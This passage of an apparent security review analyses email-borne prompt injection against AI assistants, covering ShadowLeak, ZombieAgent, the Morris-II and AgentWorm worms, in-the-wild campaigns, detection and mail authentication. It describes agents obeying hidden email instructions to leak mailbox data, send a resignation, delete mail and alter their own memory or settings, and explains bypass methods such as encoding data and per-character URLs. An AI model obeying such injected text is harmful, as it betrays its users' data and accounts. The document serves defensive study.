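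Two studies of phishing offer some indirect support. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) tested phishing warnings on 750 people, with explanations written either by hand or by one of two language models. Well-made explanations from the models reduced susceptibility to phishing at least as well as the handwritten ones. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, a survey of 489 people, advice about the specific email helped more than generic advice. So people do respond to security guidance that software generates about their mail. The warnings in the first study were meant to help, but a false summary might get the same response.

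People sometimes trust text less if they think a machine wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, cites work by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers found submissions less credible when they suspected AI had written them. An employee who has seen Copilot get things wrong might likewise dismiss a strange security notice as another mistake. But peer reviewers are expected to be sceptical, and a busy employee may read a summary less critically.

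A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could show one group the false warning in an ordinary email and another group the same warning in a summary, then count how many in each group try to call the number.

### The objection that this is ordinary phishing

Google has argued that attacks of this sort aren't really security flaws. In 2025, the security company FireTail reported that Gemini followed instructions written in special characters that it can read but screens don't display. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning the manipulation of people, and that taking action would not make users less prone to it.

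For a plain false warning, there is a lot to this. The attacker gains nothing until somebody calls the number and gives away a password, and criminals already send emails that ask for exactly that. The summary route also has a cost for the attacker, because the hidden warning reaches only people whose assistant reads the email and obeys it. Suppose that the two kinds of email are equally likely to be delivered. Let $b_s$ be the chance that a person who sees the warning in a summary acts on it, and $b_e$ the chance that a person who receives it as an ordinary email does. Using the factors for selection and obedience from the first section, falsifying the summary works better than ordinary phishing only if

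$$P(S \mid D)\cdot P(O \mid D,S)\cdot b_s > b_e$$

If a quarter of recipients summarize the email and the assistant obeys half the time (both figures are invented), one recipient in eight sees the false warning. To deceive more people than a warning written in the email itself, the one in the summary has to be more than eight times as persuasive. Trust in the assistant might make it that persuasive, but nobody has shown that it does.

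The balance changes if fewer ordinary phishing emails are delivered, or if selection becomes more likely, as it does with automatic summaries. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* says its reporter found that injected instructions could also run in the summaries Gmail generates by itself for longer threads. The user then doesn't have to click a summary button, which weakens one of 0DIN's grounds for a moderate rating. However, a stranger's first email doesn't make a long thread, so the attacker would need to get into an existing conversation or build one up.

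The comparison with phishing also fails when a summary covers more than one message, because a phishing email can't change how the recipient's other mail reads. 0DIN's formal entry describes a user who asks Gemini to summarize all their unread emails and gets a manipulated response, so text from one sender can influence an answer about every message. Martin and Yeung showed a stronger version in Google Drive, where a planted document changed Gemini's summary of a different document. None of these researchers demonstrated an email that made Gemini misreport a colleague's message, but that is a natural next step, and it could mislead the victim without a call or a click.

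Permiso's link is the clearest case of an attack worse than ordinary phishing, because the internal messages are already in the link's address and the click alone could expose them. Someone who clicks an ordinary phishing link can still notice that the login page looks wrong and close it without typing a password.

Microsoft makes the same distinction in its severity ratings. It classes a prompt injection that steals data after a click as "Important", one step below "Critical", and lists attacks that only manipulate the output separately. It recorded Permiso's finding as an information disclosure flaw, CVE-2026-26133. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) gives the score as 7.1, with a high rating for lost confidentiality and a low one for tampering. Changing only the confidentiality rating to "none" lowers the score to 4.3, or medium. That is a reasonable score for a false warning that leaks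 nothing, and it is broadly similar to 0DIN's rating of the Gemini flaw.

The flaw is worth fixing despite its moderate rating, because Google controls what its assistant writes even though it can't stop strangers from lying in emails. Google now tries to catch these attacks. According to a Google help page, Gemini may warn the user about malicious content, leave it out of the response or decline to respond. If one malicious email can make Gemini refuse to summarize a whole batch, a stranger could deny someone their summary, though that is much less harmful than giving them a false one.

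## Emails that make an assistant send, delete or remember

An email agent's tool calls can do harm directly, within the limits of the agent's permissions, whereas a false summary does harm only once a reader believes it.

### ShadowLeak

In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that searches for material for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and also let it browse the web. The security company Radware reported in *ShadowLeak* (2025) that, with both enabled, one email could make Deep Research leak data from the mailbox.

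Radware's technical account gives an example in which the attacker wants a new employee's name and home address, which are in an email from human resources. The attacker sends the victim a message about a staff restructuring, with instructions in the HTML that the victim may not be able to see. Later the victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and check everything about the new employee process. Deep Research reads both messages, adds the name and home address to a URL from the attacker's email, and opens it. It does this without asking the victim or showing anything on screen.

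Deep Research refused Radware's plain instruction to send personal data to an outside site, as well as a version claiming that the user had requested it. It treated the attacker's web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent what tools it had and read the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed as it worked, which helped them see where the attack was failing. By naming the browsing tool and blaming failures on the network, they got some requests through, though sometimes without the stolen data. The attack became reliable when they had the model encode the data first, supposedly for security, so that the software carrying out the request received only a harmless-looking string.

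EchoLeak needed the victim's browser to load an image from a permitted service. With ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's own servers, so a company's web filters and monitoring software couldn't detect it. Radware also found no comparable limit on which sites the agent could contact. An agent that can read mail and open web pages can therefore send data out even without permission to send email, so calling it "read-only" is misleading.

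Radware reports success in 100% of repeated tests but does not say how many it ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email with the same text, reported by outside researchers, and puts its success at 50% for the same user request. Both figures could be right, because Radware had several versions of the email and OpenAI does not say which version of the agent it tested. Neither figure measures whether the email would be delivered, and the user had asked the agent to check every source on the subject the attacker chose.

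Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

### ZombieAgent

OpenAI responded to attacks of this kind in part with a rule that ChatGPT could open web addresses only as it found them, without adding a name or a password to the end. On 26 September, eight days after announcing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way to bypass the rule and later published the method as *ZombieAgent*.

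The new email contained a ready-made web address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT found the sensitive text and opened the addresses that spelled it out, one character at a time, while the attacker's server recorded the visits. To keep the characters in order, Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position. A string of $b$ characters needs

$$26b + 10b = 36b$$

addresses, so twenty characters take 720. An email with hundreds of nearly identical addresses ought to be easier for a filter to spot than ShadowLeak's single one, although Radware reports no test of this.

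ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rule throughout. The rule covered how ChatGPT wrote addresses, but the choice of which address to open also conveys information. Choosing one of 36 addresses conveys $\log_2 36$, or about 5.2 bits, and enough choices can convey any message. Restricting which sites the agent may visit would close this route, whereas banning it from editing addresses only slows the transfer of data.

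Radware also attacked ChatGPT's memory, a feature that stores facts about the user between conversations and is on by default. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a conversation where it was already using connectors, the links to services such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and a connected mailbox afterwards.

In the demonstration, the user shared a file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file led it to save two rules. The first was to look up a particular email from the attacker before answering any message and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT leaked data before each answer, even in new conversations. Because the first rule only pointed to an email, an attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending another one. Radware also altered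 a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

Email alone did not achieve this persistence, because the victim had to share the attacker's file once. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025, more than eleven weeks after the first report. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, claims that thefts happened before the fix. But its text is labelled "AI generated", and Radware describes only its own demonstrations.

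### Sending a resignation and deleting mail

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent can click and type on web pages as the user would. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to write injections against the agent, using reinforcement learning to reward attacks that worked. The model could try a draft in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning about it, and revise the draft several times before settling on a final version.

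One of the resulting emails contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply. Atlas came across the email during the task, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply.

The demonstration is credible because OpenAI had little reason to invent a failure of its own product. But it is a poor guide to what an outsider could do, because OpenAI's attacker could read reasoning that the company hides from outsiders. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that Atlas flagged the email to the user after a security update. This is weak evidence that Atlas would catch a new malicious email, since OpenAI already knew about this one. A company spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks.

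OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but it doesn't say whether Atlas asked in this case. If Atlas skipped the confirmation step, a safeguard failed. The result is much less alarming if OpenAI left that step out of the demonstration or someone approved the email.

In 2025, Anthropic tested an extension that lets its model, Claude, operate the Chrome browser. In one case, an email posing as a request from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted as "mailbox hygiene". While processing the inbox, Claude deleted the user's emails without confirmation. This happened before Anthropic added new defences. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time across 123 test cases, but those cases covered 29 scenarios of browser use, so the figure isn't specific to email.

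Deletion is simpler for the attacker than theft because the attacker doesn't have to get any data out. Link filters and lists of permitted sites, which took much effort to bypass in the EchoLeak attack, do not prevent deletion.

### How a mailbox opens other accounts

Many websites treat control of a mailbox as proof of identity. A user who forgets a password gets a reset link by email, and some services send a code or link for every login. Anyone who can read the mailbox may therefore be able to log in to accounts that the owner never connected to the assistant.

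Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* demonstrates this with the same browser extension. The researchers sent an invitation to coffee with hidden instructions in its text and in an image. When the user asked for a summary of recent emails, Claude read the invitation and ran a program in the user's browser. Claude refused to run openly harmful code, but Zenity got it to load outside code that looked harmless. That code copied the contents of the Gmail inbox to Zenity's server, and Claude then wrote the requested summary.

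Zenity then took over the victim's Slack account. Its server began a login with the victim's email address, Slack emailed a confirmation code, and the program in the victim's browser read the code and passed it on. The researchers also took over an X account through a password reset and a Claude.ai account through an emailed login link. They shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with their own account, which would keep its access even if the victim changed the password.

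Login codes usually expire quickly, so an attacker has to get them soon after they arrive. Zenity's program kept checking the inbox during the attack. If an assistant reads mail only when asked, the user would have to ask during the few minutes when the code worked. An agent that runs on every incoming email doesn't have this limitation, because the email containing the code would trigger it.

Zenity gives no success rates, and no vendor fix supports its evidence. It first reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 December 2025. A month later the report was closed as "Informative", and Anthropic told Zenity that a second report was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity wrote after those decisions that the weaknesses remained. Anthropic acknowledges the general danger on a help page, which calls prompt injection the biggest risk for AI tools that use a browser and gives invisible text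 in an email as an example.

### Email that copies itself

Greshake and colleagues had raised the possibility of an injected email that spreads like a computer worm. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one and named it Morris-II, after the 1988 internet worm. They tested it only on an assistant they had written, to avoid releasing it.

The worm is a piece of text that makes a model reproduce it. In slightly simplified notation, the model $G$ turns one message into another:

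$$G(a_1 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, b_1) \rightarrow a_2 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p \,\|\, b_2$$

The double bars join pieces of text. The letters $a$ and $b$ stand for ordinary text around the worm, $j$ for wording that gets the model to obey, $r$ for an instruction to copy the worm, and $m$ for the malicious task. The output also includes $p$, the result of that task, such as a list of private details from other emails. Since the output contains $j$, $r$ and $m$ unchanged, it can act as the next input.

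The email first goes into the store that the victim's assistant searches. When the victim asks for help writing to someone else, the assistant retrieves the email, and the model adds the worm and the private details to the draft. The victim sends the draft, and the recipient's assistant stores it. The attacker receives nothing, because the worm doesn't control where the draft goes. Cohen and colleagues suggest the aim would be spam or embarrassment.

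The researchers tested the attack on 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose emails became a standard research collection. When the assistant gave the model 20 emails as context, the worm copied itself and leaked data in about a fifth of attempts to write a reply or expand the user's own text. It did worse when the assistant wrote a new email from a subject line alone. In a separate test of 20 successive copies, the success rate stayed above 90% until the eleventh copy, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the end. The researchers supplied the worm to the model at every step, so this test did not cover retrieval. The stolen data was also unreliable. In a version that collected email addresses, 26% of the addresses in the output were not in the source emails, and the share grew with more context.

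A one-in-five chance per email doesn't mean that the worm would spread. Suppose an infected user sends assistant-written mail to $n$ different people. Let $q$ be the chance that a draft contains the worm, $a$ the share of recipients with a similarly vulnerable assistant, and $s$ the share of infected drafts that users send unaltered. Each infected mailbox then infects on average

$$R = n \cdot q \cdot a \cdot s$$

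others, and the worm keeps spreading only if $R$ is above 1. With $q = 0.2$ from the experiment and invented values of $n = 100$, $a = 0.1$ and $s = 0.1$, $R$ is 0.2 and the outbreak dies out. If the assistant sends its drafts without review, $s$ becomes 1 and $R$ rises to 2. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could hide the instructions in a draft but that a person checking it would still see the leaked data.

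*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the attack still worked on Falcon3, a model released in December 2024. *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) describes an email that made Google's Gemini leak the subject line of another message through a web request, and explains how a worm could use the same method to collect contacts and write to them.

In ZombieAgent, ChatGPT sent addresses from the victim's inbox to Radware's server, which then mailed the same attack to each of them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of such attacks, classes both ZombieAgent and Morris-II as self-replicating. But Morris-II travels inside a message from someone the recipient knows, while ZombieAgent's copies come from the attacker's server. ZombieAgent's emails therefore go through the same checks as any stranger's mail, and shutting down the server stops the spread.

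The most developed worm so far arrives through chat messages, web pages or add-on skills rather than email. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent continuously on one's own machine, which had more than 40,000 active copies. The worm wrote itself into a settings file that the agent loads every time it starts. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on a private network and spread over as many as five steps. OpenClaw's default settings let the agent use its tools without a second approval. Sandboxing the agent stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

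The August 2026 review *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats the Morris-II worm as proof that such worms are feasible, not as evidence that one is circulating on public email systems.

### Harm by permission

| What the assistant may do | Worst result demonstrated | Did a person have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a message | A false security warning in the summary (Figueroa, Permiso) | No, but the reader had to act on it |
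| Search the whole mailbox and open web pages | An employee's name and home address sent to an outside server (Radware) | No |
| Draft | Private data and a copy of the worm in a draft, on a laboratory assistant (Cohen and colleagues) | Yes, the user had to send the draft |
| Send | A resignation letter to the chief executive (OpenAI) | OpenAI does not say |
| Delete | The user's emails deleted, before new defences (Anthropic) | No |
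| Write to memory | Data leaked before every answer (Radware) | No approval reported, but the user had to share a malicious file |
| Run programs in a logged-in browser | Inbox copied and accounts on three services taken over (Zenity Labs) | No, although sharing the Drive files required approval of a plan |
| Run without a user present | Agents rewrote their own settings and infected others, through channels other than email (Zhang and colleagues) | No, under default settings |

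Harm doesn't rise evenly down the table. An assistant that can search and browse may do more damage than one that can only send email, because the stolen data can include login codes. The last row is the least relevant to email, because the OpenClaw result only shows what an unattended agent can do once an attack reaches it by another route.

### Asking the user first

A confirmation request gives the user a last chance to stop an agent. It reduces the final factor in the formula for a successful attack, $P(E \mid D,S,O)$, in proportion to the user's chance of refusing. It works best when the proposed action clearly doesn't fit the task. Someone who asked for an out-of-office reply and sees a resignation letter will almost certainly refuse, but a wrong account number in an otherwise correct reply about an invoice is much easier to miss.

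Confirmation also protects only against the actions that trigger it. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent got data out by opening web pages, which did not require confirmation. Zenity's program ran even in the extension's "ask before acting" mode, because that mode did not require approval for running code.

OpenAI has since extended confirmation to web requests. Its Safe Url system tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party. It then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Showing the data is better than asking whether the agent may open a page. But a user who sees an encoded string can't tell what it contains, and a request that leaks only one letter looks even more innocent. OpenAI does not report how often Safe Url catches a leak.

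An approval request can also be too broad to be useful. In Zenity's Google Drive attack, hidden instructions made Claude add Drive to the list of sites in its plan. The user saw a reasonable proposal to read emails and help with Drive. Approving it let Claude share every file, because the approval covered the site, not specific actions on it. OpenAI advises users against instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A narrow task makes an attack harder and gives the user something to compare the agent's request with.

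Users' habit of approving requests is harder to fix. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation 30 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious (both figures are invented). A user would go about 333 days, on average, before seeing a malicious request, and until then approving every request would have been correct. A company with a thousand such users would receive an average of three malicious requests a day, and one careless approval could be enough to lose something valuable. None of the tests by Radware, OpenAI, Anthropic or Zenity measured how often people approve malicious requests, so the size of this effect for email agents is unknown.

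Asking for approval less often would help people pay attention, but each exemption leaves a gap. For example, letting an agent write freely to the user's existing contacts would allow the kind of mail through which Morris-II spreads. Fortune (2025) describes two other controls in ChatGPT. "Watch Mode" is meant to keep the user aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites, so it also depends on the user's attention. "Logged out mode" withholds the user's account credentials, which is a stronger protection but prevents the agent from reading a private mailbox.

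An agent that runs unattended has nobody available to approve its actions. It can save its messages as drafts until the owner returns, but the owner then loses much of the benefit of letting it run alone.

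## Prompt injections found in real mail

Researchers and vendors staged all the attacks described so far. On 7 October 2026, the mail-security company Barracuda described a campaign it had found in circulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. One email targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant.

The email contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open, with the password in the message, and hidden instructions for the assistant. Filters struggle to inspect a locked file, and a recipient who opened it would be led to malware or stolen login details. If the recipient overlooked the email, an assistant that obeyed the hidden instructions could describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary, which would send the recipient back to it.

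The email had the same mailbox in the From and To fields, so it looked like internal correspondence. Such a message can still reach other people, because servers deliver it to the addresses in its envelope rather than the To field. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters based on sender reputation, and the mail system gave it a trusted spam confidence score.

An attacker who relies only on a falsified summary has to do better than ordinary phishing to make the effort worthwhile. Here one message carries both a phishing attachment and an injection, so the injection only has to gain more victims than the attacker loses when filters notice the hidden text. Suppose the attachment alone deceives 10 recipients in every 1,000 and the injection adds one more (both figures are invented). The attacker still gains victims overall unless the hidden text causes filters to block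 more than about 9% of the messages that would otherwise be delivered. Injections could therefore become common in phishing mail even if assistants rarely obey them.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine reports no case in which an assistant followed the instructions. Barracuda's other examples include an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority action to change a supplier's payment details. This resembles the false Gmail warning, but there is no information on who received the email or what they did.

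Barracuda, which sells protection against prompt injections in email, analysed more than 3.1 billion emails from a single month for its 2026 threat report. In *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* (2025), the company reported malicious prompts hidden inside harmless-looking emails.

### Text aimed at security scanners

Most other injections found in real mail instead target the AI models that security products use to judge whether an email is malicious. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing*, reported a Gmail campaign that combined fake password-expiry notices with "possible" hidden prompts for automated security tools.

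In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott of the mail-security company Sublime Security describe two phishing emails from 2026. One was a fake cloud storage notice with the text of an Adidas newsletter hidden at zero size. The other posed as a health insurance message and contained a passage from a romance novel in nearly the same colour as the background. The senders apparently hoped that enough dull text would lead an AI scanner to classify the emails as harmless. Sublime's scanner flagged both. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, Wescott said he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases that week, and added, "We did not see it work."

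This is better called text salting, an older spam technique now aimed at language models as well as keyword filters. Sublime calls it indirect prompt injection, but a newsletter about trainers contains no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott say that less than 1%, presumably of the injections they see, are the kind that makes headlines, where the text openly tells a model to misbehave. If so, and if Wescott's week was typical, Sublime sees one about every two weeks at most. Bertiger and Wescott call attacks on agents that manage mailboxes "mostly proof of concept" and expect few until such agents are common.

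A month later, Sublime found a phishing campaign that used hijacked business accounts and a fake document-sharing link (Scholten and Filar, 2026, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*). Far below the link, after a long blank space, was a passage imitating the data a browser might give its built-in assistant about the user's open tabs. The passage was written in the first person, as if the model were talking to itself, and ended with a statement that the model ignored embedded instructions.

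Scholten and Filar read this as an attempt to make a scanner treat the attacker's text as its own reasoning. That is plausible, but the passage contains no request to classify the email as harmless. They acknowledge that part of it might instead be a tracking token or a marker for the phishing page. The sender could also have used a browser assistant to write the email and accidentally pasted in some of the assistant's background data. Sublime's scanner flagged the emails.

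### What the large counts contain

Some published counts run to millions of messages. The best documented one began as a search for injections and found something else.

Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026) describes how its researchers looked for a set of invisible Unicode characters. Each one mirrors an ordinary letter or symbol, so an attacker can hide a whole sentence in them, much as FireTail did with Gemini.

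The first version of the search matched any email containing these characters, including innocent ones with the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales, which are built from the same characters. With those flags excluded, most of the remaining hits came from security gateways, mailbox providers and people testing the technique.

On 8 February 2026 the search found about 21,000 messages. The next day it found more than 1.3 million, and the daily count peaked later that month at about 2.37 million. Roughly 96% of the volume came from one campaign advertising business loans. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters looking for those words would miss them. When the researchers examined a sample, they found no instructions to an assistant, so the jump in daily totals is not evidence of a surge in prompt injection. The remaining messages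 could include a few real injections, but Microsoft gives no count of them.

The trick doesn't seem to have helped the senders much, since more than 99% of the messages triggered protections in Microsoft's mail filter that did not depend on detecting the characters.

Other large figures have the same problem. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, cites a Barracuda count, but the hidden text in those emails was harmless. Hidden text isn't a reliable sign of an attack either, because legitimate messages also conceal content. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* examines how often they do.

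In *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, Addison (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace measured a 90% rise since late 2025 in the number of customer deployments showing signs of possible injection. She gives no starting number, so that could mean a rise from 10 deployments to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. She says it isn't always possible to attribute a case with certainty. She writes that prompt injection has only a handful of confirmed victims so far but names none, and her two examples are techniques that researchers discovered.

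| Source | What it counted or found | Total examined | Did an assistant or scanner obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda, via Infosecurity Magazine | One campaign aimed at a person and an assistant | Not given | None reported |
| Bertiger and Wescott | Phishing emails with hidden harmless text | Not given | No, Sublime flagged both examples |
| Scholten and Filar | One campaign with text imitating browser data | Not given | No, Sublime flagged the emails |
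| Microsoft | Over 1.3 million emails with invisible characters on 9 February | Not given | The sample contained nothing to obey |
| Addison | A 90% rise in deployments with possible signs of injection | Not given | A handful of victims, unnamed |

Google has published a count of prompt injections out of a known total, but it covers web pages, not email. Google reports searching 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month and finding 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, 2026). Some injections are a form of marketing: Microsoft found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" buttons, written to make an assistant remember and favour the company.

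Email volume is so large that even a very low rate of prompt injection could mean many attacks. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that the company detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June 2026. If one in a million had contained instructions for a mail assistant, that would be 7,600 attacks in three months. None of the figures above could distinguish that rate from zero.

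Mail-security companies have a commercial reason to make the threat sound big, so when two of them, Sublime and Darktrace, say it is rare, the claim is more believable, at least for the attacks they can recognize. Their counts might not include an email worded like normal business correspondence, as Aim's was.

A mail filter also can't provide the data for the table's last column. It can record that an injection arrived, but not whether a mail assistant later obeyed it, because that usually happens in another company's product. Google and Microsoft are unusual because they run both the mail service and the assistant, so their statements about exploitation deserve more attention.

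### How much "no evidence of exploitation" is worth

Google said in July 2025 that it had seen no evidence of real attacks using hidden text to falsify Gemini summaries. Microsoft told Aim that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Cato said it was not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Microsoft's statement is the strongest because it is a flat denial from the company that runs Copilot. Google also has access to the relevant systems, but it reported only what it had seen. Cato's statement adds very little because Cato doesn't run Copilot and would normally learn of a victim only if the victim or Microsoft told it.

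A search that finds nothing is only as informative as its chance of finding something. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that someone had used the attack, and $d$ the chance that the search would have caught it. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If $p = 0.1$, an invented figure, and the search would catch nine attacks in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1%. If the search would catch only one in ten, the probability is still about 9%, so customers learn almost nothing from the statement.

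To get a high $d$ for an attack like EchoLeak, a company would need records from each stage:

- The email itself, including its hidden markup. A delivery log with only the sender, subject and time isn't enough, and the recipient may have deleted the message.
- A list of the messages the software gave to the model for each question. The sources shown under an answer can't replace this, because Aim's email got Copilot to leave it out of them.
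- The model's raw output and tool calls. A record of what the user saw would not contain the address with the stolen data in it.
- The outgoing requests, with full addresses, from the company's own servers as well as the user's browser. In EchoLeak the request to the attacker came from a Teams service.

Investigators would also need to connect these records, since none proves much alone. The records would have to go back to when the flaw first existed, which was before Aim reported it. But prompts and answers can contain very private material, so a company may have good reasons not to keep them that long.

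Outgoing requests are probably the best place to start, because there are far fewer ways for data to leave than ways to word an injection. Addison notes that simple pattern matching on the wording either flags too much legitimate mail or misses too many attacks. Once Microsoft knew about EchoLeak, it could in principle have searched for Copilot answers that made Teams fetch an address on an unfamiliar server with extra text attached. If it kept those logs and searched them, its denial is strong evidence. A customer couldn't have done this search, because the final request never crossed the customer's network.

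### Why these attacks leave so little behind

Data theft investigations usually start from something odd, such as malware on a laptop, a login from another country, or an employee who remembers clicking a strange link. ReLeak required none of these, and the employee didn't even have to open the email. Copilot read the data while answering a question the employee had asked, so access records would look normal.

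Addison also notes that mail filters mostly look for signs that a sender wants the recipient to do something. The sender of an injection may only want the message to sit in the inbox without attracting attention. Nothing goes missing after the theft because the attacker only copies the data, and the clearest record of it is the log on the attacker's own server.

A falsified summary is even harder to trace because it may not produce any outgoing request. Someone who called the number in the false Gmail warning would probably report a phone scam, and might not mention that the number came from Gemini. Google could connect that report to the summary only if it had kept the summary, or could find the original email and recognize the hidden text. So Google's statement about summaries is probably based on a weaker search than Microsoft could have run for EchoLeak.

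Injection attempts are getting easier to count. Microsoft told customers that Defender for Office 365, its mail-security product, would start classing emails it identifies as prompt injection as high-confidence phishing, with a separate detection label. A preview began in July 2026, and Microsoft (2026) later moved the general release from early September to early October. After the release, customers on the more expensive plans can count the injections that Defender recognizes, but it won't label the ones it misses, which are the ones that reach an assistant.

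## What mail authentication and spam filters check

Mail filters have only recently begun to look for prompt injections. Mail systems have long tried to identify which domain sent a message and whether the message is spam, phishing or malware. These checks determine the chance of delivery, the first factor in the formula for a successful attack. Engineers designed most of them to protect people and their computers, before anyone was writing emails to manipulate language models.

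### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC verify

The protocols that carry mail let any server name any domain as the sender. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may use its name. The owner publishes the list in the DNS, the public directory that computers use to look up domain names. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, gives this example:

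`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.1 ip4:192.0.2.129 -all`

The record authorizes only two servers, identified by their IP addresses. When a server connects to deliver a message, the receiving server looks up the record for the domain in the envelope's return address and checks whether it lists the connecting server. Kitterman recommends also checking the name the connecting server gives for itself.

An SPF pass means that the owner of the envelope domain allows the server to send mail under that domain's name. SPF doesn't check the From field, which is what the reader sees, so a sender can put their own domain on the envelope, pass SPF, and write someone else's address in From. SPF also generally can't tell apart two people who use the same mail servers, so the mail service has to stop one customer from writing as another.

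DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) uses a cryptographic signature instead of a list of servers. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes how it works. The sending system computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of some or all of the message, signs the hash with a private key, and adds the signature and the name of the signing domain to the header. The receiving system fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS entries and uses it to check the signature.

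A valid DKIM signature shows that the signed parts of a message haven't changed since the domain signed them, and that the domain accepts "some responsibility" for the message. If the signature covers the body of an injected email, it confirms that the attacker's instructions arrived unchanged. The signing domain doesn't have to match any address in the message. Crocker and colleagues also wanted to keep email open to people who haven't been introduced, which lets a stranger write to the assistant.

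Later documents amended SPF and DKIM without replacing them. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) has a new version, which the internet's standards body published on 20 May 2026 and moved onto its formal standards track, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). It connects the other two checks to the From field. As Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, define it, a message passes if

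$$(\text{SPF pass} \wedge d_{SPF} \sim d_{From}) \ \vee\ (\text{DKIM pass} \wedge d_{DKIM} \sim d_{From})$$

Here $d_{SPF}$ is the domain that SPF checked on the envelope, $d_{DKIM}$ is the domain that signed the message, $d_{From}$ is the domain in the From field, and $\sim$ means that two domains are aligned. Strict alignment requires the domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment only requires them to belong to the same organization's domain, so mail.example.com would match example.com. A message needs only one aligned pass, from either SPF or DKIM.

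The domain's owner can also publish a preference for whether receivers should take no action on messages that fail, quarantine them or reject them. Receivers don't have to follow it. Herr and Levine note that receivers commonly use DMARC as one input to more complex filtering, and that some legitimate mail fails, for instance after forwarding.

### Why a stranger passes all three

The stranger writing to the clerk could buy a domain, publish an SPF record listing their mail server, put a DKIM key in the DNS, sign their messages and add a DMARC record. The invoice query would then pass every check, because the same domain appears on the envelope, in the signature and in the From field. Using a free account with a large mail service is even easier, because the service does the setup. The table assumes that every domain's owner has configured all three standards correctly.

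| Who sends the message | Domain on the envelope and signature | Domain in From | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forger posing as a bank | The forger's | The bank's | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A stranger with their own domain | The stranger's | The stranger's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A stranger with a webmail account | The mail service's | The mail service's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
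| A thief in a colleague's account | The company's | The company's | Pass | Pass | Pass |

By design, mail authentication checks which domain sent a message, not the message's intent, so an attacker who doesn't forge the domain can pass. Herr and Levine write that a DMARC pass "does not carry an explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message or the domain's owner, and they list content analysis as out of scope. Kitterman had already warned in 2014 that SPF may pass harmful mail, either from spammers with disposable domains or from an outbreak inside a trusted source.

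DMARC makes some injections harder. The email that got Claude to delete a user's messages posed as a request from the user's employer, and a message forging the employer's exact domain would fail the check if the employer had set up DMARC. But DMARC doesn't catch lookalike domains or false display names (the free text that mail programs show beside or instead of the address). If an assistant's software gives the model only the display name, the model can't detect a wrong address.

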